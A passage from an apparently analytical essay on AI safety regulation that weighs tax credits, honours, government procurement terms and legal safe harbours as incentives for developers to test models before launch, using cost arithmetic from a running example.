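Rewards are easier to pass into law than duties because companies seldom lobby against them. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) recommends tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and public honours. One model is the American tax credit for research on rare diseases, which shifted rich drug companies' spending towards work they had neglected. Arbel thinks AI developers similarly misallocate resources, noting that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team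 but gave it 1% or 2%.

A credit could well increase research of that kind, but it would do little to prevent a rushed launch, because developers skip tests mainly to save time. Suppose the four cancelled weeks of tests in the running example would have cost $8 million in salaries and computing. A 25% credit would save the developer $2 million if it ran the tests, but it gains $100 million by launching early.

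Companies could also claim the credit for work that mainly makes their models more capable, because safety and capabilities research overlap. Arbel replies that developers already spend so much on capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no sense. But a company could relabel research it was already doing without diverting anything, and auditors would have to argue about each project.

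Arbel's evidence for honours is weaker than it looks. Workplaces in a voluntary programme run by the American workplace safety agency receive a flag to fly and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But a workplace normally needs a below-average injury rate to earn the programme's top status, so much of the gap would exist even if the flag had no effect. A national award for business quality has an estimated benefit of $820 for every dollar spent, but that estimate relies heavily on applicants' reports of their own gains. Arbel also argues that prestige is hard to fake, though Meta's entry in the chatbot ranking suggests that a company can temporarily gain some it hasn't earned.

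Governments that buy AI can offer developers revenue as well as prestige. A contract could require a completed test plan or an external audit, and a developer that didn't comply would risk losing the sale. Larger contracts create a stronger incentive. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million. Even if one company won all of it, that would be less than 1% of the $26 billion in annual revenue assumed for the developer in the earlier example. Contracts may matter more as spending grows, or if banks and hospitals copy the government's terms.

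The same power can discourage caution. The Center for American Progress describes how the Defense Department tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the terms of a contract for classified systems. Other developers might conclude from this that setting conditions on the use of their models is bad for business.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it has followed a recognised practice. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one to businesses sued over a data breach if their security programme follows a standard such as NIST's. A safe harbour for AI developers would aim to let them use completed tests in their defence in court.

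But protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developer whose model is most dangerous. In the running example, a disaster would cost the developer $2 billion, and skipping the tests adds one percentage point to its probability. Suppose the law excuses a developer from that whole cost if it finishes the tests, and let *r* be the chance of disaster that remains after testing. A developer that skips the tests expects to pay (*r* + 1%) × $2 billion, and one that finishes them pays nothing. The protection outweighs the $100 million gain from launching early only if *r* is at least 4%. At that level, a model that passed every test would still carry an expected harm of 4% × $20 billion, or $800 million, and its developer would have no financial reason to reduce it further.

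A narrower safe harbour avoids some of this harm. It could shield a developer from punitive damages but still require it to compensate victims, or it could prevent what the developer learns from a voluntary incident report from being used against it in court. California moved in this direction with S.B. 813. In April 2026 Thomas described the bill as offering liability benefits to companies that passed an audit, but the final law offers a smaller benefit by letting the audit count as evidence.
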